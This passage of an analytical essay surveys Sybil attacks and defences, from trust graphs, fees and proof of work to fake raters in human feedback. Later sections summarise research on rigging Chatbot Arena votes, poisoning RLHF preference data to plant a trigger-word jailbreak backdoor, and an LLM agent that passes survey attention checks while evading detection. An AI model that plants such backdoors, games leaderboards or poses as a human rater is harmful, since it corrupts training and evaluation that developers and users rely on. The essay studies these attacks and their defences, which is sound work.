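Each link in the graph has a direction and a capacity, which is the amount of money one agent trusts another with. The first capacities come from TrustRoots, a set of agents that Zhang and colleagues assume to be honest. When a buyer wants to pay a seller, a program searches for paths from buyer to seller that together have enough spare capacity. If it finds them, a contract on a blockchain transfers the money and reserves that capacity so no other payment can use it. The buyer then rates the service. A good rating frees the reserved capacity and adds new capacity from buyer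 to seller equal to the payment. A bad rating destroys the reserved capacity. If the buyer gives no rating before a deadline, the contract frees the reserved capacity but adds none.

Every path from an honest buyer to a dishonest seller includes a link from an honest agent to a dishonest one, so the money at risk at any moment can't exceed the total capacity of those links. If there are two such links with a capacity of 10 each, the limit is 20. The attacker can add thousands of identities and give them capacities of 1,000 towards each other without changing the limit.

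Zhang and colleagues tested this on a graph of 1,055 nodes built from Ethereum transactions. They designated parts of it as hostile and added up to 10,000 Sybil identities behind them. The money at risk stayed the same as identities were added, whereas it grew in proportion to their number under simple rules based on the number or value of good ratings. The test is a useful check on the software but weak evidence about real markets, because its design fixed the capacity leading into the hostile region.

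The limit also applies only to a single moment. Sellers can do honest work for a while to earn more capacity, and then cheat. They can also sell something whose faults buyers don't notice before the deadline. When it passes, the contract frees the capacity and the same seller can cheat again, so total losses over a year could be far higher than the limit.

Dishonest buyers can also destroy capacity between honest agents by leaving unfair ratings. Zhang and colleagues prove that the damage is at most H − 1 times what the attackers have paid to honest agents, where H is the maximum number of links in a path. With H = 10, an attacker who pays one dollar can destroy up to nine dollars of capacity and may later get the dollar back as a refund.

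The protection also blocks some honest agents' transactions. On the Ethereum graph, 44% of the sampled payment requests were for more than the available trust could support by any route. Even with paths of up to ten links and up to eight paths per payment, AgentValve accepted only half of all requests. Under the same settings, it accepted every request on an artificial graph of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, so a denser market might have fewer refusals.

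### AgentRank: agents that call one another

In *Internet 3.0*, Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025) propose AgentRank-UC, a ranking for choosing which agent to hire. It combines usage (how often others call an agent) with competence (how well the calls turn out). An agent can raise its usage by belonging to a clique whose members keep calling one another.

The usage score works like PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. Imagine a token that moves between agents. With probability α it moves from its current agent to one that this agent calls, and otherwise it jumps to an agent chosen from a fixed starting distribution v. An agent's score is the share of time the token spends there:

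x = αPᵀx + (1 − α)v

Here P is the table of who calls whom, with each row adding up to 1. A clique that makes all its calls internally keeps the token until the next jump. Krishanamachari and Rajesh prove that a clique S can hold at most α + (1 − α)v(S) of the total score, where v(S) is its share of the starting distribution. This limit is weak, because with α = 0.85, a common choice for PageRank, a clique with 10% of the starting distribution could in principle hold 86.5% of the score.

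They calculate a competence score in a similar way, from the success, quality, speed, cost and safety of calls, and multiply the two scores together after weighting them. In a simulated market with three types of task, they added a clique of 5 to 10 mediocre agents that preferred to call one another. After 36 rounds, the results were as follows:

| Ranking based on | Clique's share of total rank | Average ability of the top ten agents outside the clique |
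|---|---|---|
| Usage only | 14–17% | 0.77–0.83 |
| Usage and competence | 11–12% | 0.81–0.85 |
| Competence only | 8–9% | 0.82–0.86 |

Adding competence reduced the clique's advantage, but leaving out usage reduced it further. The other experiments used 100 agents. If this one did too, an equal share for the clique would have been 5–10%.

The experiment's main weakness is that the clique never reported false outcomes. The simulation drew the outcome of each call from the called agent's true ability, even when both agents belonged to the clique. In the proposed system, the calling agent reports the outcome, so a clique could report every internal call as a success. Krishanamachari and Rajesh recognise this threat and suggest auditing 1–5% of the relationships between agents in each period, but they didn't simulate false reports or audits.

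Krishnamachari and Rajesh also didn't let the clique grow. If the starting distribution v gives every identity an equal share, a new identity gains some usage score even if nobody calls it. An attacker who adds 900 identities to a market of 100 honest agents gets 90% of v and, with α = 0.85, at least 13.5% of the usage score. They suggest giving verified agents a larger share of v, which would help but requires someone who can verify them.

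In *Trust Without Trusting*, Kroehl (2026) instead tries to measure independence by the pattern of endorsements. The design, from the company MolTrust, puts two organisations in the same cluster if the overlap between their endorsements exceeds a threshold of 0.8. The planned rules require at least 101 organisations in at least four clusters, with no cluster holding more than 33% of the total weight. Anyone can repeat the calculation from published data. But an attacker who controls the endorsers might be able to keep the overlap just below the threshold, and Kroehl says the thresholds are untested under attack. MolTrust's registry had only dozens of agents and endorsements at the time.

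## Making extra identities costly or useless

Resource tests work best when participants have roughly equal resources, and vouching depends on someone choosing whom to trust first. A designer can also give up on an exact count and either make extra identities take more resources than they are worth or choose rules that give no advantage to someone who holds several.

These were minority approaches in the early literature. Levine and colleagues reviewed 90 papers that mention the Sybil attack and grouped them by their response to it. About half either recommend a certifier or describe the problem without proposing a solution. Fifteen suggest resource tests, and only five suggest recurring costs or fees.

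### Fees and deposits

Suppose an online market lets accounts vote each month on which product to feature. One seller's product is 100 votes behind, so 101 extra accounts would put it in front. Being featured is worth $600 a month to the seller, or about $5.94 per extra account, so the attack is profitable if each account costs less than that.

With a one-off fee of $6, the seller spends $606 once and gains $600 every month, or $7,200 over a year. A one-off fee would have to be above $71 to make the attack unprofitable over that year. A monthly fee of $6 is enough, because the seller would lose $6 every month. Levine and colleagues also report that recurring fees deter attacks better than one-off fees. Puzzle-based systems have to keep retesting identities for the same reason.

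Honest participants have to pay the monthly fee too. If the market has 1,000 honest accounts, they pay $6,000 a month in total to prevent an attack worth $600. *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (2020) describes a similar drawback of defences that use up computing power, which consume energy and money even when nobody is attacking. Earlier work had shown that honest participants can sometimes spend less in total than the attacker, but not when people join and leave often.

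A refundable deposit is cheaper for honest users. Suppose each account has to deposit $60, and the market has a 10% chance each month of detecting a Sybil account and keeping its deposit. The attacker expects to lose $6 per account per month, while an honest user gives up only the interest on the deposit, which is 25 cents a month at a 5% annual rate. But this requires someone who can identify Sybil accounts reasonably well, and each honest user they wrongly accuse loses $60.

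A system can also require human time for each identity. *Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems* (2020) treats hash puzzles and CAPTCHAs, small tests meant to be easy for people and hard for software, as versions of the same defence. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) points out that attackers can pay people in low-wage countries to solve CAPTCHAs, or get visitors to another website to solve them unknowingly. Attackers can sometimes buy existing accounts too, as happens with rater accounts. An attacker's real cost is that of the cheapest way to get an identity, which may be well below the official fee.

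Fees are less useful when the attacker has much more money than the honest participants. For example, an anonymity network with 1,000 honest relays might charge $10 a month per relay and pick the first and last relay for each message at random. An attacker who controls both can match the sender with the recipient. Adding 111 relays, for $1,110 a month, would let the attacker do this for about 1% of messages, and adding 1,000, for $10,000 a month, would raise that to 25%. An intelligence agency might consider that cheap, while the fee could drive away volunteers who earn nothing from running a relay.

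### Weighting by resources

Bitcoin is a payment system in which no central body keeps the records. Under a method called proof of work, computers called miners compete to add each new block of transactions by solving a hash puzzle similar to Douceur's. A miner's influence depends on its computing power. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023) explain in *Permissionless Consensus* that this influence doesn't depend on how many identities the miner uses.

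In one model of the mining puzzle, a miner with enough power for five attempts draws five random numbers and keeps the smallest, since smaller numbers are better solutions. If the miner splits into two identities, one with two attempts and one with three, the identities still draw five numbers in total, so splitting doesn't improve the miner's chance of a good solution.

Proof of stake replaces computing power with cryptocurrency that participants lock up. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden note that most major blockchains other than Bitcoin now use it, including Ethereum. Someone who locks up 3% of the coins gets 3% of the influence, whether they use one identity or a thousand.

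Both methods favour the rich. *Fortytwo* (2025), which describes a network of AI models that rank one another's answers, makes this objection and proposes testing participants' capability instead. That may keep out weak models, but someone with enough hardware could still pass the test under several names.

A designer might want to reduce the advantage of wealth by giving rich participants less than a proportional share of the votes, but this brings back the incentive to split. For example, if an identity's votes equal the square root of its coins, a person with 100 coins gets 10 votes from one identity, and 100 votes from a hundred identities with one coin each. In general, if w(x) is the weight of an identity with x coins, splitting never pays only if

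w(x) + w(y) ≤ w(x + y)

for all x and y. Someone with 100 coins must therefore have at least 100 times the weight of someone with one. Without a way to tell people apart, a designer who wants splitting to be useless can't give the rich less than their proportional share.

### Does Bitcoin refute Douceur?

Douceur wrote that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible "except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions". Bitcoin looks like a counterexample, because it keeps a large number of strangers in agreement about who owns what, and no certifier checks who they are.

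Bitcoin makes Sybil identities useless for gaining influence over the ledger, but it doesn't do what Douceur said was impossible. Anyone can still create as many identities as they like, and nobody can tell from the blocks how many people are mining.

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that some such replacement for counting is necessary, using a standard problem called Byzantine agreement. Each participant starts with a 0 or a 1, and the honest ones must eventually settle on the same answer. If everyone, including the attackers, starts with the same number, that number must be the answer. No protocol can guarantee both if identities are free and unlimited, even when attackers make up a tiny fraction of the participants and every message arrives on time.

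Their proof compares three situations, here with 1,000 participants:

1. Everyone starts with 0. There are 999 honest participants, including Ann, and one attacker who invents 999 more, all of whom behave like honest participants that started with 1. Since everyone really started with 0, the honest participants must answer 0.
2. Ann still starts with 0, but the other 998 honest participants start with 1. The attacker invents 999 identities so that Ann receives exactly the same messages as before. She can't tell the difference, so she answers 0, and the other honest participants have to agree with her.
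3. Everyone starts with 1, but Ann is now a second attacker and behaves as if she had started with 0. The 998 honest participants receive the same messages as in the second situation, so they answer 0. They should have answered 1.

Two attackers among 1,000 participants are enough for the result to hold, and in a larger population their share can be arbitrarily small. The proof allows honest participants unlimited computing power and any cryptographic tool, but it assumes that the attacker can simulate any number of participants without extra resources. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden point out that the result no longer holds if each participant has only one identity, because an earlier protocol for that case tolerates attackers who make up less than a third of the participants.

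Bitcoin makes participants use computing power, so nobody can simulate extra participants without it. Its security then depends on an assumption about who has that power. *The Bitcoin Backbone Protocol* proves Bitcoin secure if an attacker has less than half of the total power and messages travel quickly enough. The tolerable share for an attacker falls as the network becomes less synchronised. Users can't verify from the blocks that the assumption about computing power holds. If one company secretly owned 60% of the mining power under twenty names, the ledger might look normal until the company attacked.

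Bitcoin is secure as long as attackers together have less than half of the mining power. This condition is weaker than the equality between participants that Douceur's resource tests require, because it allows one miner to have a million times as much power as another. Bitcoin therefore shows that strangers can cooperate without a certifier under less demanding assumptions than Douceur considered, if their task doesn't require them to know how many there are.

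Not knowing who is taking part still makes agreement harder. Lewis-Pye (2021) proves in *Byzantine Generals in the Permissionless Setting* that no proof-of-work protocol can reliably reach agreement if messages may be delayed for an unknown length of time. When few messages arrive, participants can't tell whether most of the others have switched off their machines or the network is slow. Proof of stake can overcome this if everyone with coins in escrow stays online, because the ledger lists those coins. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that agreement is then possible if attackers hold less than a third of the stake. However, the ledger lists only keys and amounts, and one person may own many of the keys.

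### Making a shared list with puzzles

Puzzles can also produce a shared list of identities, which is closer to what Douceur had in mind. Aspnes, Jackson and Krishnamurthy suggested the basic method in 2005. Each participant solves a puzzle that combines the participants' challenges, as in Douceur's proposal for answering several challengers at once, but also includes the solver's public key. Participants accept a key if its solution contains the challenge they issued and arrives before the deadline, so an attacker's computing power limits how many keys it can get accepted.

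Honest participants may end up with different lists of accepted keys. An attacker can leave Ann's challenge out of a puzzle but include Bob's, so that Bob accepts a key that Ann rejects. Later protocols solve this by having participants forward every key they receive and rank it by how late or irregular it was, with 0 for a key that met all the rules. Forwarding ensures that if one honest participant ranks a key 2, and 2 is not the worst rank, no other honest participant ranks it worse than 3. Participants then exchange further messages to turn these similar rankings into a single list, which contains every honest participant and no more Sybil identities than the attacker's computing power allows.

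The time needed to build the list grows with the ratio of everyone's combined computing power to that of one honest participant. Unequal computing power therefore makes the list both slow to build and easy to fill with Sybil identities. Even a successful protocol gives only a maximum number of Sybil identities, and calculating that maximum requires knowing how much computing power the attacker has.

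### Auctions and exchanges

Sometimes a designer can avoid counting identities by checking the work itself. As Levine and colleagues point out, someone with a thousand identities can't convince anyone that they have factored a large number unless they have done so. When checking takes as much effort as doing the work, the designer has to rely on spot checks. Levine and colleagues cite research on volunteer computing projects such as SETI@home that found it better to pay a large reward for a correct result and check some of the results than to send the same job to several participants and reward the majority.

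When there is no correct answer to check, the designer needs rules that give participants no reason to use extra identities. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004) studied this problem in auctions. A rule is false-name-proof if each participant does best by reporting their true preferences under a single identity, even though they could use several.

The well-known Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction lacks this property. Bidders state what they would pay for each combination of items, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total bids. Each winner pays the amount by which their presence reduces the value the other bidders get. If everyone has only one identity, nobody can gain by lying about what the items are worth to them.

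Suppose the auctioneer is selling two adjoining plots of land. Ann would pay $100 for both but nothing for just one. Bob values each plot at $40. If they bid honestly, Ann wins and pays $80, the value Bob would have got without her.

Now Bob opens a second account, and each of his accounts bids $90 for a different plot. Their combined bid of $180 beats Ann's $100. Ann would have won if either account had been absent, so each account pays the $10 difference between her $100 bid and the other account's $90 bid. Bob gets both plots for $20 and makes a profit of $60. If he had bid $180 for the pair from one account, he would have paid $100 and lost $20.

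The auctioneer can't just reject such bids, because Carol and Dan, two strangers who each value a different plot at $90, would bid the same way. One solution is to sell both plots as a single lot, which goes to the highest bidder at the second-highest price. A second account then doesn't help Bob, but Ann wins against Carol and Dan even though the plots are worth $180 to them together and only $100 to her. Levine and colleagues give a more general rule that removes the benefit of splitting, which is that a bundle must never cost more than its parts bought separately. In the original auction, the bundle would have cost Bob $100, but he could get the parts for $20.

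Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, asks whether a large market solves the problem. The paper examines a mechanism called BRACE, in which participants trade bundles of indivisible goods at prices calculated from everyone's reports. In BRACE, the gain an identity can make by misreporting shrinks as the market grows. One owner can still use many identities, though, so Nag looks at the fraction α of identities whose reports an attacker changes. Under certain assumptions about demand,

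change in prices ≤ (L/γ) × α

where L measures how strongly demand responds to a change in the reports, and γ how strongly it responds to a change in prices. If the constants stay the same, changing 10 reports out of 100 could move prices a hundred times as far as changing 10 out of 10,000.

A larger market doesn't protect against misreporting if the number of Sybil identities grows with it. Nag proves that the protection extends to owners only if the largest owner's share of the identities tends to zero. An owner who keeps 10% of the identities as the market grows can still profit from misreporting if shifting prices in some direction benefits them. Fairness between identities also doesn't guarantee fairness between owners.

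Nag also calculates a cost that would deter these attacks. In a market of n identities, keeping an identity should cost at least

K / √n + M / n

where K and M are constants (this leaves out a small correction to the first term). If the market grows from 10,000 to a million identities, the first part falls to about a tenth and the second to a hundredth. A large market can therefore charge much less per identity. But an operator would need to estimate the constants, and the assumptions about demand, which include a unique set of balancing prices, don't follow from the design of BRACE.

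### Reputation

Levine and colleagues describe a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric reputation system can resist Sybil attacks. A system is symmetric if participants' scores depend only on the pattern of links between them, not on who they are.

In the proof, an attacker copies the whole network of endorsements. Suppose a market has 1,000 participants and publishes who endorses whom. An attacker with the lowest score creates 1,000 new identities, one for each existing participant, and has them endorse one another in the same pattern. Each copy is in the same position as its original, so a symmetric rule must give both the same score. One of the attacker's identities therefore ties with the most trusted participant.

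Levine and colleagues list PageRank as a symmetric system. AgentRank's usage score has the same weakness if its starting distribution gives every agent an equal share. Starting from trusted seeds instead makes attacks harder, because an attacker can't copy the seeds' position and must first earn trust from people connected to them. It also makes it harder for honest newcomers to join, since they have to provide benefits to others before they receive any.

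### Voting rules that ignore numbers

In voting, rules that give no advantage to copies have to ignore almost everything about the numbers. Suppose voters choose between A and B, and let p(a, b) be the probability that A wins with a votes for A and b for B. An existing supporter of A must not gain by voting again:

p(a + 1, b) ≤ p(a, b) whenever a is at least 1

Supporters also shouldn't do better by staying at home, since otherwise the rule would discourage honest voting:

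p(a + 1, b) ≥ p(a, b)

Both can be true only if p(a + 1, b) = p(a, b). Once A or B has one vote, more votes for it make no difference. If the rule treats the two options equally, each must have a 50% chance whenever both have at least one vote. The rule can choose A when everyone votes for A, but it must decide a 999 to 1 result by a coin toss.

Vincent Conitzer proved in 2008 that, for any number of options, the most responsive rule that meets these requirements and treats all options equally picks two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one, it wins, and otherwise the rule tosses a coin between them. With a thousand voters, someone will usually disagree, so in practice the rule is close to a lottery.

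A fee lets the rule give some weight to how many people vote for each side. Suppose each vote costs $1 and nobody values their side winning at more than $100. The rule can then let each vote raise its side's chance of winning by one percentage point, because a second vote would cost $1 and be worth at most $1. If 70 people voted for A and 30 for B, A would have a 90% chance of winning.

However, a person's first vote also costs $1 and changes the probability by one percentage point. Anyone who cares only about the outcome, and values it at less than $100, would do better not to vote. And if one supporter of B is rich enough to value winning at $10,000, that person can buy 90 more votes for $90 and make B certain to win.

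## What fake raters can do to human feedback

A developer collects human feedback to learn which answer more people prefer, so the developer can't use a voting rule that ignores how many raters chose each answer. Fake raters can therefore change the result. A fake rater is an identity that someone uses to push ratings in a chosen direction, such as one person's tenth account or a program posing as a person.

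### Three kinds of pool

Paid raters are probably the hardest to fake, since an attacker has to get an account past the vendor's screening or buy one. But each account can have a lot of influence. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) reports experiments on a set of about 42,500 comparisons that Anthropic had published. At two minutes per comparison, one person could supply 1% of a set that size in 14 hours. An attacker may not need a second identity unless the vendor limits how many comparisons each account can do.

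On an open voting site, an account may require only an email address, and some sites don't require even that. A single vote among more than a million has almost no effect on the rankings, but neighbouring models on a leaderboard can be so close that a few hundred votes would swap them.

The third pool is a product's ordinary users, who can often click a button to rate a chatbot's answer. Creating an identity takes one sign-up, and a single rating has very little weight among millions. Rando and Tramèr warn that preference data, already hard to check, may become harder to check if developers automatically include feedback from millions of untrusted users. The pool is most vulnerable on subjects that few users ask about, where a small group of fake users can outnumber the real ones.

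### How many fakes reverse a preference

Suppose 70% of honest raters prefer answer A to answer B, and a share f of all ratings comes from fakes who always choose B. The observed share for A is then

0.7 × (1 − f)

With no fake ratings, the Bradley-Terry model puts A ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If a tenth of the ratings are fake (f = 0.1), A's observed share is 63% and its lead falls by more than a third, to 0.53. B comes out ahead when f exceeds 2/7, or about 29%.

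If a share p of honest raters prefer A, the fakes produce a tie when f = 1 − 1/(2p). Close contests are much easier to reverse:

| Honest raters who prefer A | Share of fakes that produces a tie | Fakes per 100 honest raters |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 2 |
| 55% | 9% | 10 |
| 70% | 29% | 40 |
| 90% | 44% | 80 |

Attackers need to supply 29% of the labels only on the comparisons they care about. If those make up 1% of all comparisons, the fake raters supply about 0.3% of all labels. The same number of fake ratings, spread evenly over every comparison, would only lower a 70% preference to 69.8%.

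This is why rare subjects are a problem for ratings from ordinary users. Suppose a chatbot's users give a million ratings, 500 of them on answers about one small company. An attacker can reverse a 70% preference on that subject by adding just over 200 ratings, about 0.02% of the total.

A reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated, so it generalises from the rated ones instead of keeping a separate tally for each pair. Honest ratings on related subjects may therefore offset some of the fake ones, and fake ratings may affect subjects on which the attacker submitted none. Finding out how fake ratings change a model takes experiments, because the arithmetic covers only the data.

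### Rigging a leaderboard

A leaderboard is simpler, because it publishes the fitted scores directly. Two studies from January 2025 tested attacks on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors write their own prompts, and the site hides the two models' names until they vote. It ranks all models by Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the votes. Both research teams warned the site beforehand and ran their attacks offline on past votes, so they didn't affect the real ranking.

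Hiding models' names makes it harder to vote for a favourite, but Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that models can still be identified by their writing. On suitable prompts, a simple classifier based on word counts could distinguish a chosen model's answers from others' with more than 95% accuracy. They then simulated an attacker who adds votes to about 1.7 million real ones, voting only when the classifier recognises the chosen model.

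Six of the eight possible one-place moves among the top five models took fewer than 1,000 votes. For example, moving an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro from second to first took 696. Pushing a version of GPT-4o from third to fourth took the most, 3,125, partly because that model already had over 77,000 votes. At the bottom of the table, moving a model one place took between 126 and 259 votes.

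The attacker also has to wait for the target to appear. Those 696 votes required about 45,000 rounds, most of which the attacker sat out. This gives the site something to limit, as Huang and colleagues show with a formula for the cost of an attack:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × (price of an account) + N × (cost of a round) + (cost of the classifier)

Here N is the number of rounds and m is the number each account can play. Without defences, one account is enough and the attack costs about $440, nearly all for the classifier. If the site allowed 50 rounds per account and accounts cost $1 each, the attacker would need 900 accounts for 45,000 rounds, adding $900. Rejecting repeated prompts looks far more effective. Huang and colleagues estimate that preparing a classifier for each new prompt costs about $2.20, or $99,000 for 45,000 rounds.

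Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, cast doubt on that figure. They trained one classifier to tell 25 models apart, and rigging still worked on prompts from outside its training data. They also found that an attacker can raise the target model's rank by voting on two other models, for instance by lowering the score of a rival ranked just above it, because the site fits all the scores together.

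Min and colleagues tested this on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. With 20,000 rigged votes, an attacker who tried to influence only the target model's own matches raised it by about four places on average, while one who used every match raised it by about ten. Adding up to 100,000 votes from other users reduced the ten-place gain by no more than about one place. They also report that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a model's rank. They count every round as a vote, so their vote counts should be compared with Huang and colleagues' counts of rounds. The targets were mostly well down the table, so a gain of ten places doesn't mean that an attacker could move a tenth-ranked model to first.

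Both research teams tested defences that look for unusual voting. Huang and colleagues calculated how likely an honest user would be to cast each user's votes, and flagged the least probable 1%. This caught attackers who voted randomly when their target was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking. Publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking made these attackers detectable too, but it also misled everyone else.

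Min and colleagues tried three defences:

- **Suspending accounts that repeat the same choice** removed 80% of the gain from an attacker who abstained whenever the target was absent. An attacker can get round this by varying the votes.
- **Comparing each account with normal voting** caught some strategies. When the attacker cast about 20% normal votes, detection fell to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.
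- **Discarding unlikely results** reduced the gain but didn't eliminate it. Even when the filter dropped every vote against a model with more than a 70% predicted chance of winning, the target still rose by six or seven places.

The third defence also damages data from honest raters. If people prefer A to B 75% of the time, it discards the 25% of votes for B and leaves A with 100% of the remaining votes.

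By January 2025 the site had bot protection from Cloudflare, rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users. It also discarded votes if an answer revealed a model's name, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. Its operators told Huang and colleagues that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. This is only mildly reassuring, because a careful attack would look like ordinary voting.

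### Poisoned preference data

Attacks on training data have to work through more steps, because the false labels first affect a reward model, which then guides the training of another model. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr tested whether a malicious rater could plant a secret word that would make a model comply with harmful requests. The attacker wrote prompts containing the word and labelled the more harmful answer as the better one.

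A small amount of false data corrupted the reward model. Without poisoning, the smaller of two reward models preferred the safer answer in about 73% of test cases. With 0.5% of the labels poisoned, or 212 comparisons, that share fell to about 43% when the secret word was present. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74% even with 10% of the labels poisoned, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

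The fakes did so well with 0.5% of the labels because only their prompts contained the secret word, which made f 100% on comparisons with that word.

Getting the behaviour into the final model was harder and took about 5% of the labels, or 3% if the attacker concentrated on a single harmful topic or the developer trained for longer. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the full procedure was "surprisingly robust" and that 5% might be impractical for an attacker. In their dataset, 5% is about 2,100 comparisons, which one rater could do in two working weeks at two minutes each. If the vendor limited every account to 100 comparisons, the attacker would need 22 accounts, so the limit would only help if the vendor could stop one person from opening that many.

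The experiment favored the attacker by assuming that nobody checked the labels and that the developer used the same prompts in both stages of training. It used models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The results did not clearly differ between the two sizes, but that is weak evidence about much larger models.

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured how much it matters which labels an attacker reverses. They reversed 5% of the labels in a safety dataset to try to make a model write longer answers, which would cost users more when a company charges by length. In one version they picked the labels at random from comparisons where raters had preferred the shorter answer, and in the other they looked for reversals that would strongly favour length without doing much harm to safety.

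| Training data | Average answer length (tokens) | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63 | – | 7.4% |
| 5% reversed at random | 74 | 57% | 13.7% |
| 5% reversed by choice | 86 | 73% | 9.9% |

With the same number of false labels, the targeted version roughly doubled the increase in length and caused less of the harm that might have alerted the developer.

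*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, May 2026) gives a theory of how to choose labels for such an attack. It covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model. Each comparison pushes the model's parameters in some direction. Yang, Xu and Lai prove that, for a simplified class of models, reversing one label changes the total push by an amount that doesn't depend on the current parameters.

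An attacker who wants a particular model therefore has to find labels whose reversal cancels the clean data's push away from it. If G is the size of that push, the attacker needs at least

G / (2β)

reversals, where β is a setting of the training method that determines how strongly each comparison pushes. With G = 20 and β = 0.1, the minimum is 100. G is the combined push of all the comparisons, so doubling the dataset with similar comparisons would normally double the minimum. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier result that attackers who add false comparisons, instead of reversing existing ones, also need a number proportional to the size of the dataset. In both cases, the share of false labels matters more than their absolute number.

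Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no attack with a given number of reversals can succeed. The conditions are roughly that each label has little effect and that the labels push in very different directions. In a small test on real preference data, their methods found the right seven labels to reverse out of 50. They had chosen a target that reversing those seven would reach, so the test shows that an attacker could find the right labels, but not that reversing 14% is normally enough. The attacker also needs access to the whole dataset. Someone inside a data vendor might have this, but an ordinary fake rater sees only the comparisons the vendor assigns.

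### Looking for fakes in their answers

Comparing each rater with the others is a simple check that works well against fakes who click at random, but a targeted attacker can pass it easily. In the 70–30 example, an honest rater agrees with the majority 70% of the time. A fake who votes with the majority on everything except a targeted 1% of comparisons would agree with it 99% of the time and look like the best rater in the pool. The attacker has to predict the majority's choices, but a good AI model could probably predict many of them.

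Operators can also mix in known-answer items, which are comparisons whose correct answer they already know. If the attacker targets 1% of the subjects and the operator draws 50 such items at random, there is a 61% chance that none of them covers a targeted subject. Dismissing raters after a single mistake isn't practical either, because an honest rater who gets each item right 95% of the time has only an 8% chance of getting all 50 right.

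Attention checks ask raters to follow an instruction or recall something they have just read. According to *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, these checks suited a time when the main concern was human error, but they weren't designed for an adversary who adapts to them. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (PNAS, November 2025), Westwood tested how badly they now fail. He studied surveys, but survey panels resemble paid rater pools because both pay strangers a small fee to answer questions online.

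Westwood built a program around OpenAI's o4-mini model with a general prompt of about 500 words. For each survey, the program received an invented age, education, income and home state, and it kept a record of its answers so that later ones would be consistent with earlier ones. It also simulated reading time, mouse movements and typing mistakes. In 6,000 trials across 20 attention checks, it made 10 errors, a pass rate of 99.8%. Researchers sometimes set tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution. The program declined 97.7% of these tasks.

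He also calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Each poll had about 1,600 respondents, and the races were very close, as in the first row of the table of ties above.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that passing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a panel. Platforms such as Prolific track accounts over time, check devices and look for anomalies across many surveys, and Westwood didn't test whether his program could pass those checks. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the objection is reasonable, because a vendor that sees the same account every week has far more evidence than a researcher with one questionnaire.

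### The case for filtering

The best evidence that filters can work comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave a survey containing 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to several kinds of AI agent and to respondents on seven platforms. Five tests separated people from agents well. The most effective checked for unusual typing, such as keystrokes that were too fast or too evenly timed.

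Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five tests. All the commercial agents with simple instructions failed, as did all six agents whose designers knew nothing about the tests. Failure rates on the platforms ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that recruits through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of those failures may have come from people who pasted text or looked up answers.

One designer, who knew all the tests and could practise on them, built an agent that the tests never caught. The agent cost $6.23 per survey, for a survey that paid $1. That should deter people who want the money, but not necessarily those who want to change the result. Running such an agent 52 times, the most that any of Westwood's polls required, would cost about $324, plus the price of the accounts. Tests that analyse typing also don't work on raters who only click on the better answer.

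Even an imperfect filter can help a lot. Suppose 10% of ratings are fake, and a filter removes 80% of the fake ratings and a random 5% of the honest ones. In the 70–30 example, the filter raises A's lead from 0.53 to 0.77, close to the true 0.85. But if the honest ratings it removes all come from people who prefer B, A's lead rises to 0.94, which exaggerates the majority's preference.

### Honest minorities

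Honest raters can be inconsistent, too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two sets of human ratings and found one person who had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In the other set, where people rated how harmful prompts were, 17% of the paired ratings for prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. The inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks, and raters' personal characteristics barely predicted it.

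The more inconsistent raters tended to see less harm. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would produce a better reward model.

Consistent disagreement is also hard to interpret. Suppose 300 of a pool's 1,000 accounts nearly always prefer the shorter answer. They could belong to 300 people who dislike long answers, or to one person imitating such people. If the ratings are identical in both cases, any calculation that uses only the ratings must treat the cases the same way, so it can't exclude the fake accounts in one without excluding the real people in the other. The operator needs information about who holds the accounts to tell the cases apart.

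## Who could certify that raters are different people

A company that pays raters can learn far more about them than their ratings reveal. It decides who may join, and it can ask to see a passport before it pays anyone. This makes it a central authority. Douceur's result applies to systems without one, so it doesn't rule out an accurate count of the company's raters. The company may still miscount them, because applicants lie, checks cost money, and a vendor that sells ratings in bulk has little to gain from discarding some of them.

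A developer who buys comparisons from such a vendor needs the vendor to ensure that nobody can open a second account, that the person who enrolled is still the one doing the work six months later, and that this person judges the answers without handing them to a chatbot. A vendor can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, a rater who opened a single account with genuine documents can lend it to a cousin, who can let a chatbot do the rating.

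### One account per person

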